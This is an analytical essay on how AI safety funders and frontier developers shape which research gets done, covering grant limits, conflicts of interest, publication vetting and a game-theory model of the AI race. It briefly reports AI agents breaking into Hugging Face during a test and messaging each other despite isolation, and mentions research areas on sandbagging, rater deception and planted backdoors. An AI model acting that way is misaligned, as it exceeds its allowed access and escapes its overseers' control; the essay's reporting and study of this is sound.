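He was much less critical of how the funder treated critics of developers. He thought Open Philanthropy had become fairly relaxed about attacks on OpenAI, since the fight over Sam Altman's firing as OpenAI's chief executive had already ruined that relationship. He considered criticising Anthropic only "slightly risky". In his view, mixing praise with criticism was safe, but telling the company that it was harming the world or ought to stop would count against the critic. He added that Open Philanthropy used to be much worse about this, and that its concern for reputation did more damage elsewhere.

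This matters for two of the five questions. One possible answer to whether safety-focused developers speed up the race is that Anthropic has done harm, and anyone who studies a pause has to take seriously the idea that Anthropic should stop. If Habryka is right, people who say either too bluntly face a small penalty, though he named nobody who had been penalized. Because he is a critic of the funder who believes its grants do more harm than good overall, his view that this problem is minor carries some weight.

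Another commenter, who was more tolerant of political caution than Habryka, thought Open Philanthropy had steered so many people towards evaluations and safety frameworks largely because of a bias towards trusting the developers. The commenter also claimed to have seen the funder try to block people who wanted to explain the risks of AI to policymakers, usually on the grounds that they were too inexperienced. But the commenter allowed that some of this gatekeeping might have prevented harm, and said it had become less severe.

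A third thought there was a simpler explanation. Open Philanthropy then listed only two grantmakers for technical safety, so it funded few technical projects of any kind, and people who imagined a huge programme with a blacklist were overestimating its size. Habryka largely accepted this, but he put its technical grants at about $50 million a year and called it by far the biggest funder. A staff of two could explain many refusals, but not why Lightcone lost funding it was already receiving.

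Muehlhauser replied in a post around the end of 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of what it saw, and that most of the outside guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said it advised more than twenty donors besides Good Ventures and, over the previous year, had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently dropped. He also said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, some of whom doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all.

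Muehlhauser's post praised right-of-centre policy work as urgent and neglected, and said that his team regularly recommended it to "several funders". A reader asked why that sentence left out Good Ventures. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said that the boundaries were fuzzy, might change, and were a long way from Habryka's "even slightly". The limit was real but narrower than Habryka had claimed, and outsiders learned of it because a reader noticed the omission.

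Muehlhauser did not think the limit should change what anyone did. He said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for this work, and his team had found only a few opportunities above its bar after years of searching. Habryka replied that earlier choices by the team and Good Ventures kept the team from meeting most of the people who could do the work. Muehlhauser invited him to send those people to the open call for governance proposals.

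Both could be right, since a funder whose contacts mostly lean left will honestly find few good conservative proposals. If the shortage was real, the number of right-of-centre grants should have changed little after Good Ventures relaxed its limit in October 2025. If the limit had been holding people back, the number should have risen once the change became known.

Muehlhauser wrote that frontier companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that criticism of reckless behaviour was too rare. Because some readers doubted that his colleagues and grantees ever criticised the companies, he later posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. Habryka asked about two of the people named. One worked at the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded before and would consider funding again. The other was a journalist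 at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. The colleague checked again and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, so Muehlhauser withdrew that name and a second journalist from the same section.

The list shows that people who take this money can still criticize the companies, which disproves the crudest version of the accusation. But Muehlhauser called it a convenience sample, so it is weak evidence of how often people hold back. It also covers only what staff and grantees have said, not which studies get funded. A grantee can criticize OpenAI online and still be unable to find $600,000 for a study of whether Anthropic made the race worse.

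Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much Good Ventures' preferences matter. Habryka estimated that the foundation accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, excluding grants that other donors would have made anyway. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his AI governance team, and Habryka conceded that governance might be an exception. Good Ventures' share of the money in 2025 was at most about 80%, which supports Muehlhauser, but nobody knows how many of the other donors' grants would have happened without Coefficient.

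### What the 2025 call for proposals asked for

Private motives are hard to check, but Open Philanthropy has published a list of the technical research it wanted. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if there were enough good proposals. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks.

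The call described 21 research areas. It starred eight as favourites and marked three with a dagger, which meant a high bar and a suggestion to choose something else. Here is where the five questions come in:

- **Whether safety-focused developers speed up the race:** no area.
- **Whether preference-based training mainly adds capability:** no area asks this. The nearest is on whether models trick human raters into giving them scores they don't deserve. Frequent trickery would be bad news for the training method, but it wouldn't settle how much of the method's benefit is commercial.
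- **Who assesses safety frameworks:** again nothing direct. One area covers models that deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous capabilities. Safety frameworks depend on such tests, so the results could undermine them, but the area doesn't cover who should do the checking.
- **How a pause would work:** no area.
- **Whether funders test their own assumptions:** the area called "conceptual clarity" invites arguments for and against existing research agendas, including ones that Open Philanthropy was offering to fund.

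None of the 21 areas explicitly includes any of the questions, though three come close if read generously. One of those three is marked with a dagger, and the other two are unmarked.

Most of this has an innocent explanation. The call was for technical work, and the race and a pause are mainly matters for economists, lawyers and political scientists. Open Philanthropy had separate calls for AI governance and for better tests of capabilities. The governance grants would be the fair comparison for questions about the race and a pause.

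The starred favourites are more informative. One is to find inputs that make a model competently do things its developer clearly tried to prevent. Another is to test whether standard safety training can catch or remove bad behaviour that researchers have deliberately planted in a model. Elsewhere in the call, the funder writes that developers have so far failed to build models that reliably follow their own safety specifications. A funder trying to spare the companies embarrassment wouldn't write this. But all of it concerns faults in the models, which a developer can fix and may be glad to hear about, rather than the developer's decisions, such as when to release a model or whether to build it.

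Open Philanthropy (2025) explained the dagger on "conceptual clarity" in its detailed guide to the areas. It warned that the topic had attracted interest out of proportion to the progress anyone could make on it, and admitted that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones. In the call, it also said that the whole list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. The guide's standards for critics of a research agenda were sensible: Open Philanthropy required them to understand the agenda deeply and preferred people with first-hand experience of the work. But these standards also favour critics who have built a career in the agenda they would be criticising, and the economists from the invented team would be unlikely to meet them.

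The other two daggers marked new model designs that would be easier to understand and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. On the second topic, Open Philanthropy admitted in the guide that it was "extremely far from certain" that the current research directions would be enough, and it offered planning grants of three or six months to people with a different idea. It was open about these doubts but much less willing to fund work on them than work on its preferred topics, and it gave lack of progress as a reason.

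Model evaluations have attracted more funding. They reportedly accounted for 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024, though this figure is unverified. Even if it is right, it counts grants for testing what models can do, not for people who would judge whether a company had kept its promises.

### Shares, family and new money

Many people suspect funders of self-interest because of their ties to developers. The biggest tie may be Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, reports that he invested in the company's first two funding rounds and estimates that he holds between 0.8% and 2.5% of it. It also reports that he moved $500 million of the stake into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. These figures are unconfirmed. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it floated on the stock market in November 2026, a stake in that range would be worth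 between $12 billion and $38 billion.

If that is even roughly right, Anthropic's share price has a large effect on how much Moskovitz can give away. He gains nothing personally from shares that he has put beyond his own use, but the vehicle that holds them will have less to spend if Anthropic does badly, so the people running it still have a reason to hope the company does well. Habryka, who was looking hard for bad motives, did not mention the shares in his accusations and attributed the limits to party politics and reputation.

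According to Fortune (2025), Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, joining in the year Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. He now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. The potential conflict of interest was greatest when he helped run Open Philanthropy and she helped run Anthropic. He has since left Open Philanthropy, and Berger's letter describes an almost completely new leadership team there in 2025. One commenter in the dispute thought Karnofsky's departure had made the funder more cautious, because he had been its shrewdest political leader.

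Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers staff who have ties like these. Grant investigators must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could overlap with their grants, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can range from telling the other approvers to taking the investigator off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. These rules would apply, for example, to an investigator who picked up the proposal about the race and whose husband worked at Anthropic.

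The published summary covers only people who work at Coefficient and has no rule for a donor who owns part of a developer. This omission is understandable, since a donor can't easily recuse himself from decisions about his own money. But it leaves the largest financial tie outside the procedure, and Coefficient's staff have more reason to anticipate the donor's preferences than anyone else's.

Future funding may be much more closely tied to developers. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. One per cent of the founders' pledge would roughly equal what Coefficient expects to commit to AI and related risks in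 all of 2026.

There are reasons to expect less than this. The pledges are for charity in general, and how much will go to AI safety is unknown. UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026), citing TechCrunch, quotes the company as calling them "revocable" and not legally binding. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares at the IPO. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that the share price fell below the IPO price within a week, and that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity.

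The field has relied on money like this before. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, was briefly a second large source of funds until it collapsed in 2022. Moskovitz recalled that its arrival felt like progress towards having several large donors, though he did not think it was enough. FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and Fortune reports that the stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers. After the collapse, grantees faced demands to return money. Transformer quotes the argument that recipients of honestly earned Anthropic shares could not face such demands, even if the AI boom ended and the company failed. That seems right, but future gifts would still be worth less if the share price fell.

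The OpenAI Foundation, which may already be the field's second-largest philanthropic funder, is in a similar position because its wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Its trustees may be sincere about safety, but research that slowed OpenAI's sales would reduce the money they have to give.

Having more funders will probably make it easier for a refused proposal to find money elsewhere. How much easier depends on whether the new donors' interests differ from those of existing funders. Anthropic's founders might fund a question about Moskovitz's past grants, and they would probably not object to a study of OpenAI. A study of whether Anthropic sped up the race would need a donor with no stake in Anthropic, and after the flotation such donors provide a smaller share of the available money. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so it will be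 some time before anyone can judge them by their grants.

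## How developers affect what is studied and published

When a funder turns down a proposal, the researchers can look for money elsewhere. Frontier developers are harder to work without, because they own the models, keep the records of how people use them, and employ many of the people who understand the models best. A developer can edit or withhold its employees' papers, choose what they work on, write the contracts they sign when they leave, and decide what outsiders may do with its models and data. Technology companies have done all of these things, but it is much less clear how often this kept anyone from answering an AI safety question.

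### Review before publication

The best-documented case is from 2020, when Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its existing checks of scientists' papers for slips such as leaked trade secrets. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes how Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

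Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) includes more of the same article, with a longer list of sensitive topics that includes China, the oil industry, self-driving cars and any study of bias in Google's own services. Shortly before a study of content recommendation came out, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges.

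Google declined to comment on the article, but Reuters later obtained a recording of a February 2021 staff meeting. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that Jeff Dean, the executive in charge, called the research review confusing and said he had asked a senior research director to clarify the rules. An email from Nicholas Carlini detailed how Google's lawyers had altered a paper he co-wrote on extracting training data from language models. At the February meeting, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, managers promised a questionnaire that would sort projects by risk and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

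By then Google had also pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI group. One of them, Timnit Gebru, had refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing, and Gebru says the same, but Google called her departure an exit.

This is strong evidence that Google altered what its scientists wrote. Eight current and former employees described the review, reporters saw internal documents, and Google managers admitted in a recorded meeting that something had gone wrong. It is weaker evidence about research that was never done or published, since several of the documented changes were to the tone or wording of existing papers. The rule about consulting lawyers before starting a project may have mattered more, because a scientist who gives up at that point leaves no draft that reporters could find.

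In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research before publication. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition* mentions a six-month delay on some papers and several rounds of approval. DeepMind said it still shared a lot of research but that its policy had changed. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, and reports that teams working on the Gemini models now get more resources than research teams.

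Self-interest would explain why DeepMind held back Google's own poor results, but it doesn't easily explain holding back OpenAI's, since a company that only wanted to look good would have published them. DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would publish unflattering results about Google in return, or its managers may have become wary of publishing anything. Most of what they delayed may have been ordinary trade secrets, such as better ways to train models. Delaying that work would be bad for science, but it has little to do with unwelcome questions. DeepMind confirmed only the general change of policy, and the claims about particular papers come from former staff.

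Reporting from 2026 is mostly about companies' priorities. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January, notes that companies now keep private some research they might once have shared. By August, some DeepMind researchers thought the push to improve and sell Gemini was crowding out open-ended science, according to Fortune (2026). Neither article describes a manager blocking a particular safety finding.

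### What employees work on

A company can usually influence what its employees publish by choosing what they study, without censoring their papers. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) takes this account from WIRED, whose sources were anonymous. Some of them said that OpenAI had become cautious about work on job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

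OpenAI denied suppressing anything. A spokesman said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was also the company putting AI into the world and had to "take agency for the outcomes". That could mean OpenAI should offer a remedy when it publishes bad news, but an economist with a worrying estimate and no remedy could also take it as a reason to delay publishing.

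Both accounts may be true, because a team can grow while the range of work it is allowed to publish shrinks. Comparing the studies the team proposed with the ones it published would resolve most of the disagreement.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had made a milder complaint a year earlier. eWeek quotes him as saying that it had become hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave "more freedom to publish" as one of several reasons, along with more independence and the chance to work on issues that affect the whole industry. He also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. Fortune (2024) reports that when he left, OpenAI disbanded his team, which studied readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and spread its staff across the company.

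Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety there remained by that August. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in an organised way. His count is one critic's estimate, but if he is right, industrial selection can happen inside a company as well as through its grants. The people who mind the restrictions leave, and those who stay can honestly say that nobody stops them from doing the work they want to do.

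Researchers can continue their careers after leaving a developer. Cunningham, who co-wrote research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, now works at METR, a third-party evaluator. His METR staff page, *Tom Cunningham*, lists work on how long a task AI systems can complete and on AI that improves itself, but not on jobs. OpenAI still has the ChatGPT usage data.

Findings about job losses can also be unwelcome to one developer and not to another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of white-collar work. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulation that would suit it. If Sacks is right, research predicting job losses helps Anthropic, and the company's willingness to discuss the subject reveals little about how it would treat a finding that hurt it.

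### Contracts and subpoenas

From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public because Kokotajlo, a departing employee, refused to sign and gave the details to Vox reporter Kelsey Piper. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

Nobody seriously disputes these facts. Their effect on research is harder to judge, because nobody can count the articles that former employees decided not to write. But some of the five questions depend heavily on what insiders know. A researcher who wanted to know whether a rival's launch had made OpenAI cut short its safety testing would have to ask people who were there. For about five years, those who had left had a financial reason not to answer.

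OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 are much more contested. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that the company served two in early August, one naming Encode, a non-profit that works on AI safety policy, and the other its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In an account reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy arrived as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and that OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. He waited to tell the story until the governor had signed the bill, so as not to distract from it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas.

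Kwon answered that the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on and OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, he also said that sending a sheriff is standard procedure and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53, only commented on how it fit with other standards.

That explains some of the requests. If a rival is suing a company, the company may reasonably ask whether he is paying its critics. It's harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill for the lawsuit, or the Midas Project's contacts with journalists, which The Decoder says OpenAI demanded in a nearly identical subpoena. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, oppose OpenAI, so their reading of its motives deserves some caution. But whatever the motive, a small organisation that receives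 a subpoena has to find a lawyer.

The groups mainly campaign, and none of these accounts mentions anyone dropping a study, so the lawsuit is poor evidence of a direct effect on research. Still, a cautious university lawyer who read about it might advise a professor against a project on OpenAI's corporate conduct.

### Access to models and data

Outside researchers can query a public model as any customer can, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists records that only the company has: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to fine-tune the model and the results of internal tests. Companies publish some studies that use these records. Anthropic, for example, built Clio, a tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues point out that it covered people who used Anthropic's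 app but not businesses that reached the model through its programming interface.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an earlier example from social media. In the mid-2010s most platforms gave researchers extensive data, but they cut back after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' data. Most now offer researchers little or nothing. X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

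Conditions on access can also distort results. Platforms typically require researchers to delete anything the platform has removed, which protects users' privacy but makes any count of harmful posts too low. Facebook's data-sharing programme, Social Science One, kept researchers waiting for almost two years. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing from the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate, but a company with nothing to gain from accurate data can make such mistakes by accident.

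The clearest cases of companies influencing research on their products come from social media. There is no comparable record yet for AI developers, but they have the power to restrict research. A researcher who tries to get a model to misbehave may be breaking its terms of service, and the company can close the account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and others proposed a "safe harbour", under which developers would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith.

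A safe harbour would protect the tester but wouldn't give anyone the logs, so Strauss and colleagues want companies to release data in tiers. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Strauss and colleagues compare this with banking, where the law requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from being sued for doing so.

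Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving researchers access, since chatbot conversations can be very private and a competitor could pose as a researcher. Tiered access would address some of these concerns, but it would not help much with questions about a company's decisions, because researchers can't learn from chat logs why executives released a model when they did. Evaluators whom a developer invites to test unreleased models get better access than ordinary academics, but the developer sets the terms.

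### What companies and universities publish

None of these cases shows what developers publish overall, which Strauss and colleagues tried to measure by counting papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

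They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out promotional posts and system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI. They did not search Meta's website, so they probably undercount Meta's research.

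To find papers on safety and reliability, Strauss and colleagues first searched for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", which roughly halved the set. They then used an OpenAI model to remove papers that didn't belong, which left 1,178, and to sort those into eight categories. Strauss and colleagues give three different names for the model, so it isn't clear which one they used for each task. When a paper's authors came from several institutions, they split the credit, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

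With credit split in this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers, of which 255 (about 17%) were on safety and reliability. The universities produced 3,578, of which 438 (about 12%) were on these topics. Company papers had about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for university papers. The company figure is an underestimate because the data left out one of OpenAI's most cited papers, on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations.

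Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities gave far more attention to ethics and bias. Policy and governance, the category closest to most of the five questions, stayed a low priority for companies throughout. Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for eight areas they considered high-risk. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, as shares of all the generative AI papers in each group.

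| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
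| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Together these areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but they didn't test either cause. They also work for the AI Disclosures Project, which wants companies to release more data. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but it is a reason for caution about the causes they propose.

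The keywords are crude. The finance row includes any paper with "finance" or "financial" in its title or abstract, and only 18% of those papers were about safety. A paper on teenagers who fall in love with chatbots would not appear in the behaviour row unless it used a word like "addictive" or "persuasive". The data also end in March 2025. *Studying People to Study AI* cites large experiments on emotional reliance and flattery from 2025 and 2026, so research has been growing on at least one of the topics that had few papers.

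### Whether a thin topic shows avoidance

Universities don't sell chatbots, yet they published almost as little on these areas as the companies did, so embarrassment can't explain their 6%. The 93 experts surveyed for *Studying People to Study AI* reported more practical obstacles to research with human subjects. They rated lack of time highest, followed by lack of funding and lack of participants. One interviewee needed $300,000 for a study of how people interact with AI and gave it up after losing a grant. Another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000.

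Most of those reasons don't apply to companies, which have money and millions of users, so the two columns could be low for different reasons. A professor may want to study how a chatbot affects lonely people but be unable to afford it, while a company could easily do the study but prefer not to. If the company also refuses to share its data, it makes the professor's study harder. The comparison with universities makes avoidance seem less important, but it doesn't rule it out.

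Companies gave accuracy about twice as large a share of their papers as universities did, probably because they can sell a more accurate model. They did this even though it is embarrassing for a company when its model makes up a legal case, which suggests that companies will publish on an awkward subject if they expect to profit from fixing the problem. There is little profit in fixing misinformation, and companies gave it about a third of the share that universities did. The gap was similar in medicine, but a simpler explanation there is that several of the universities have medical schools.

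Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies study. In the whole database, Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering what users see, although large AI companies do this every day and must have tested many methods. Leaked documents show that Meta investigated Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health in detail. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta employees accused the company of hiding research on risks to children who used its virtual reality products, and said its lawyers had advised them not to collect some of the data. Meta said any deletions were to protect children's privacy.

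Counting papers also misses bias in how companies design and analyse their studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two Facebook studies. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted a result if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10% of the time. When Meta and outside academics looked for effects on the 2020 election, they used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. Leaving the platform appeared to cut votes for Trump by 2.6%. The probability of chance alone producing a result that strong was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. They reported no significant effect, although the result would have met the standard used in the well-being study.

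The election researchers were right to use the correction, and the two studies may have had different teams who never consulted each other. But if a company tends to apply looser standards to evidence of benefits than to evidence of harms, its published record will make its product look better than it is, even if every paper is honest.

Strauss and colleagues' figures don't clearly show growing secrecy either. Google DeepMind's output fell more steeply between 2023 and 2024 than that of any other institution except Meta, whose numbers are unreliable. This fits the reports of tighter vetting. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, and protecting commercial products is unlikely to explain the declines at the universities.

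### Damaging findings that developers published

Developers also publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic's researchers co-wrote several of the best-known papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In one of them, people and the models trained to imitate their preferences sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one, and Anthropic trains its own models on such preferences. In 2025 Anthropic described how people had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. Google DeepMind researchers tested their company's models for dangerous capabilities and rated persuasion the most worrying.

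As far as outsiders can tell, nothing forced the companies to publish this work. Its publication is evidence that developers do not suppress everything that embarrasses them. But most of it, like the research topics that Open Philanthropy starred, concerns faults in models or the behaviour of criminals, not the companies' own decisions.

The most damaging recent disclosure is OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that the agents had been exchanging messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The report is damaging because it concerns a failure of OpenAI's own controls, not just a fault in a model.

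However, Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack to OpenAI, so OpenAI had to say something. That doesn't fully explain why it published a detailed technical report, on the same day as outside investigators' accounts, when it could have tried issuing only a short apology. Perhaps the company wanted other developers to learn from what had happened, or perhaps it expected METR's findings to come out anyway and preferred to publish its own version alongside them.

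## Whether safety-focused developers speed up the race

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of building safe AI. In 2021, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competing company, which they said would put safety first. Both are now frontier developers, so people who feared that others would build AI carelessly have twice added a strong competitor to the race.

Whether safety-focused developers have made the world safer depends on what Google, Meta and others would have done without them, which nobody can observe. Anthropic would welcome evidence that they have and be embarrassed by evidence that they haven't. So would Coefficient Giving, which, as Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

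### What each side claims

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from building AI depends on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. If he is right, it matters a great deal who the developers are. A careful company at the frontier can set norms that others copy, do safety research on the most capable models, and tell governments what it sees.

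The best evidence that safety-focused developers influence the industry concerns norms. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They add that these frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Governments might have acted anyway, and a company can publish a framework without behaving carefully. Still, fewer companies would probably have adopted one if a charity had proposed it.

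Critics reply that a careful company, like any new competitor, gives its rivals another company to beat. It also attracts investors' money and skilled researchers, some of whom would otherwise have worked on something harmless or criticised AI companies from outside. And it makes the work respectable, so an engineer who would hesitate to build a technology that might kill everyone may feel better about it if thoughtful people who share the worry are already doing it.

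The two sides can accept most of each other's facts, but they disagree about how much a safety-focused developer speeds up its rivals and how much its example makes them safer.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about extra competitors into a small piece of game theory. Its rules are simple:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
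- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, and only that AI matters. A team can therefore make up for a lack of skill by skimping on precautions.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

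The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 0.8, enmity is 0.5, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. In equilibrium both choose a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 1.25 percentage points (0.01 divided by 0.8). Winning is worth 0.4 more to it than letting the rival win (0.8 times 0.5), so it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 1 percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

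If a third team just like the other two joins the race, the same small cut in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by 1.25 points, which is still a gain of 0.005. But each team now wins only a third of the time, so its expected loss from the cut falls to 0.0033. All three teams therefore keep cutting until safety drops to 0.53. The risk of disaster is then 47%, even though the third team is no more reckless than the others. With *n* teams, the safety level is *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*), capped at 1, which is total safety.

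Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. These are the risks of disaster from their formulas, with µ at 0.8 and enmity at 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 47% |
| Only its own capability | 64% | 70% |
| Everyone's capability | 49% | 61% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak knows that it can win only by skimping on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is at least 0.5 ahead takes every precaution.

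In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row was close to reality, since AI groups knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies now test their models constantly, so the other two rows fit better. When a company already knows its own strength, publishing its results lowers the risk from 64% to 49% in this example, but raises the two-team risk from 33% to 42% if enmity is 1 and µ is 2. A careful company that publishes its test scores might therefore reduce the risk or increase it, depending on how much the companies mind losing to one another.

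Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With the importance of skill (µ) at 4 and enmity at 0.5, adding a third team reduces the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%.

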